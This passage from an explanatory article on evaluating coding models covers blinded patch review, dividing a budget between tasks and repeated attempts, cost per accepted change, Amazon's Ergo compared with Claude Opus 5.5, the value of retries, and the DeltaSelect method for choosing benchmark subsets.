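The company runs the attempts in random order, so a slowdown at the hosted service or an update to a software package is unlikely to affect one model more than the other. A script then strips the patches of model names, harness signatures and anything else that would identify their source.

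One engineer reviews all the patches for a given task, so a strict reviewer is equally strict with both models. The order of the patches is random because a reviewer understands the task better by the last one. For each patch, reviewers record a verdict, the minutes spent and a guess at which model wrote it. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed and their expectations may have influenced their verdicts.

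Review time matters because the cost formula assumes it is the same for both models' patches. If the small model's patches take 14 minutes each to review, each review costs $21 instead of $15.

### Dividing the budget between tasks and attempts

Preparing a task costs the company about $60 of an engineer's time. One attempt by each model, with both reviews, costs $32.20. A task with K attempts per model therefore costs about $60 + ($32.20 × K), so more attempts per task leave money for fewer tasks.

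The best division depends on where the noise comes from. Suppose that, for the difference between the two models on one task, the variance between tasks is 0.10 and the variance between runs is 0.20. With n tasks, the standard error of the average difference is then √((0.10 + 0.20/K)/n). A budget of $9,400 allows these designs:

| Attempts per model and task | Tasks | 90% margin for the difference |
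|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | ±9.0 points |
| 2 | 75 | ±8.5 points |
| 3 | 60 | ±8.7 points |
| 5 | 42 | ±9.5 points |
| 10 | 24 | ±11.6 points |

Minimising the variance for a given budget leads to a general rule:

best K = √( (run variance / task variance) × (cost of preparing a task / cost of one attempt by each model) )

Here the result is √(2 × 60/32.20), or 1.9, so the company chooses two attempts at each of 75 tasks. If automatic tests did all the grading, a pair of attempts would cost only $2.20, and the best number of attempts per task would be about seven. If the tasks were already prepared, as in a public benchmark, the company would do better to try as many tasks as it could once before repeating any.

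The two variances have to come from a pilot. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a recommendation by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer to use at least 20 pilot runs and warns that a small pilot can understate the variance. Errors in the estimates matter little when choosing K, since the margins for one, two and three attempts are nearly equal, but they could leave the margin wider than planned.

With a margin of ±8.5 points, the small model also has to do at least as well as the frontier model in this sample to pass the decision rule. If the two were truly equal, it would pass only about half the time. The test should identify jobs for which the small model is clearly unsuitable, but it is too small to reliably show that the model is good enough.

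### What the company finds

Reviewers accept 75 of the small model's 150 patches and 120 of the frontier model's:

| Type of job | Small model | Frontier model | Gap, with 90% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine changes | 41 of 50 (82%) | 43 of 50 (86%) | 4 ± 15 points |
| Bug fixes | 22 of 50 (44%) | 41 of 50 (82%) | 38 ± 15 points |
| New features | 12 of 50 (24%) | 36 of 50 (72%) | 48 ± 15 points |
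| All jobs | 75 of 150 (50%) | 120 of 150 (80%) | 30 ± 8.5 points |

Across all jobs, an accepted change costs 15.20/0.5, or $30.40, with the small model and $21.25 with the frontier model. If nobody had to review the patches, the small model would be cheaper, at $0.40 compared with $2.50. The two models cost the same per accepted change when a review costs $2.80, which is less than two minutes of an engineer's time. The small model's tenfold price advantage therefore makes little difference to this company, because most of its costs come from review.

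The results clearly support keeping the frontier model for bug fixes and new features. For routine changes, the interval runs from 11 points in the small model's favour to 19 points against it, so the rule doesn't determine which model to use. Preparing hundreds more routine tasks would cost more than the company could save in a year.

The company can continue the comparison with less extra work by using routine changes, which engineers have to review anyway. For one month, it assigns each new routine job to one of the two models at random and submits all patches under the same name. Anthropic lists such tests on live work as a way to measure real outcomes, though they are slow and need enough traffic.

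Suppose reviewers accept 291 of the small model's 350 patches (83%) and 298 of the frontier model's 350 (85%). The gap is 2 points, with a 90% interval from −2.5 to 6.5, which satisfies the rule. An accepted routine change now costs $18.28 with the small model and $19.97 with the frontier model. Handing over all the routine changes would save about $1,000 a month, so it would take more than nine months to recover the $9,400 spent on the test.

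### Amazon's cost comparison for Ergo

Amazon published a comparison of this kind in December 2026 when it released Ergo, an open-weight model. Amazon (2026) reports that on held-out programming tasks drawn from its own businesses, Ergo passed 65.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task. *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) quotes AWS, Amazon's cloud division, as saying this is a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which implies about $14 per task for Opus.

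The Rundown AI advises teams to compare the cost of an accepted result, including retries and review. If a review costs $15 and reviewers accept exactly the patches that pass the tests, an accepted patch costs about $25 with Ergo and $34 with Opus 5.5. Ergo stays cheaper until a review costs about $40. Its advantage is larger than the small model's in the invented example because Opus 5.5 costs $14 per attempt, which is substantial even compared with the cost of a review.

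Reviewers may accept passing patches from one model more often than from the other. Amazon also scored code quality against a rubric, on which Ergo got 32.1 and Opus 5.5 got 49.6. If reviewers accepted 60% of Ergo's passing patches and 75% of Opus 5.5's, the two models would cost the same at about $19 per review.

The result also depends on the tasks. On the public benchmark DeepSWE, Amazon measured 74.2% for Ergo and 71.3% for Opus 5.5, so the order reversed. Bien's *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents* compared the two models on a different kind of work, turning a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. With one run each, Ergo cost $0.21 to $0.35 and Opus 5.5 cost $1.04, or three to five times as much instead of ten.

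This is weak evidence about models for a workstation. *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time. Its total is about 40 times that of a model with 27 billion parameters.

### When retries help

Because the small model's attempts are so cheap, the company might let it retry after a failure. Retries help more when the model's success on a task varies between attempts than when it always solves the same tasks. At a pass@1 of 50%, a model with a 50% chance of solving every task on each attempt has a pass@3 of 87.5%, while one that always solves the same half of the tasks stays at 50%.

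Retries also require a way to recognise a good attempt. Suppose an engineer reviews up to three attempts per task, at $15.20 each, and stops at the first good one. The model with even odds on each attempt needs 1.75 attempts per task on average, so an accepted change costs 1.75 × 15.20/0.875, or $30.40. This is the same as without retries, though the company gets more accepted changes. The model that never solves half its tasks needs two attempts per task on average, and its cost per accepted change doubles to $60.80.

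The company made two attempts at each task, so it can check where its small model falls between these cases. Both attempts succeeded on 27 tasks, only one succeeded on 21, and neither succeeded on 27. The model's pass@2 is therefore 64%, compared with 75% for a model with even odds on every task. After a failed attempt, a second succeeds only 28% of the time, so each additional accepted change from retrying costs $15.20/0.28, or about $54. Giving the failed tasks to the frontier model would be cheaper if it solved more than about 31% of them.

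If automatic tests rejected every bad patch before an engineer saw it, the company would pay for only one review per accepted change. Each accepted change would then cost 0.20/0.5 + 15, or $15.40, with the small model and 2/0.8 + 15, or $17.50, with the frontier model.

Real tests let some bad patches through, and each one requires another review. The small model produces more bad patches, so it needs more of these reviews. Its cost advantage disappears once the tests pass about 19% of both models' bad patches. The *SWE-ABS* results put this share at 36% or more for SWE-bench Verified, and a company with tests that weak would find the frontier model cheaper. Few everyday coding jobs have evaluation data as reliable as the flight-delay experiment's.

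### Cheaper tests with DeltaSelect

After choosing a system, a team will keep adjusting the system's instructions and tools, but it can't review hundreds of patches after every change. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) describes a way to choose a small set of benchmark tasks for testing such changes. The method needs a benchmark on which many systems have already attempted every task several times. Conn used DeepSWE, with 22,417 usable attempts by 50 combinations of model and reasoning effort on 113 tasks.

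DeepSWE normally scores an attempt as pass or fail. DeltaSelect instead uses the share of the new tests that the attempt passes, so a nearly finished patch counts for more than an empty one. It then looks for tasks on which a single attempt is a good indication of a system's score on the whole benchmark:

1. For one task, it picks one of the four recorded attempts at random for each system.
2. It calculates the correlation between these results and the systems' full scores. A value of 1 means that they lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means no linear relationship.
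3. It repeats this 10,000 times and keeps the fifth percentile, the value that about 95% of the correlations exceed.
4. It ranks all tasks by this value and goes down the list, adding every task that still fits the budget.

Most of the 113 tasks are poor indicators when a system attempts them only once. Just 22 reached a fifth-percentile correlation of 0.50, and only 11 did with pass-or-fail scores.

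Passing half the new tests can mean very different things on different tasks, so DeltaSelect fits a straight line for each task that converts this share into an estimate of the full score:

estimated full score = α + β × share of new tests passed

The final score is a weighted average of these estimates, with more weight on tasks whose line fits the old results closely. The tasks, lines and weights then stay fixed while the developer changes the system.

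Conn estimated the savings from running fewer attempts for two hosted models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, whose full scores differ by 20.3 points. The full set of 898 scored attempts cost $3,063.63. One attempt by each model at each of the nine highest-ranked tasks would cost $113.08, about a 27th as much, with a projected p-value of 0.047.

The figure of 27 overstates how much the choice of tasks saves, because a gap of 20 points doesn't require four attempts at every task. One attempt by each model at 109 tasks would cost $740.58, with a projected p-value of 0.004, and using the nine tasks instead would cut that cost by a factor of 6.5. The projection also assumes that the measured gap equals the expected one. In a real test, the measured gap would fall below the expected one by chance about half the time, and the result would then miss significance. Conn chose the tasks and calculated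 the savings from the same data, so the savings would probably be somewhat smaller on new data.

Conn also used eight tasks to improve the instructions for a coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. Thirteen evaluations cost $27.86 in total. The cost of running the agent on the eight tasks fell 58%, from $4.18 to $1.75 (p = 0.008). Its score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The same model scored 45.5% for $1.34 without the special instructions when its reasoning effort was set to medium instead of low. Trying that setting first would have been a simpler way to get a similar result.

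Published scores did not predict results in Conn's own harness. At low effort, the published attempts implied a score of about −0.5% on the eight tasks (the fitted lines can fall below zero), while the model scored 20.4% in OpenAI's Codex harness. A team therefore has to measure its starting point in its own harness before it changes anything.

Conn intends DeltaSelect for comparing two versions of one system and warns against using it to rank models. A handful of tasks can miss an ability that the full benchmark covers, and a developer who keeps tuning on the same eight tasks may improve the agent only on those. The method also selects tasks that track the overall score. In the invented company's test, the small model scored 30 points lower overall, although the two models were nearly level on routine changes. DeltaSelect's subset could easily leave out the jobs that the small model does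 well enough.
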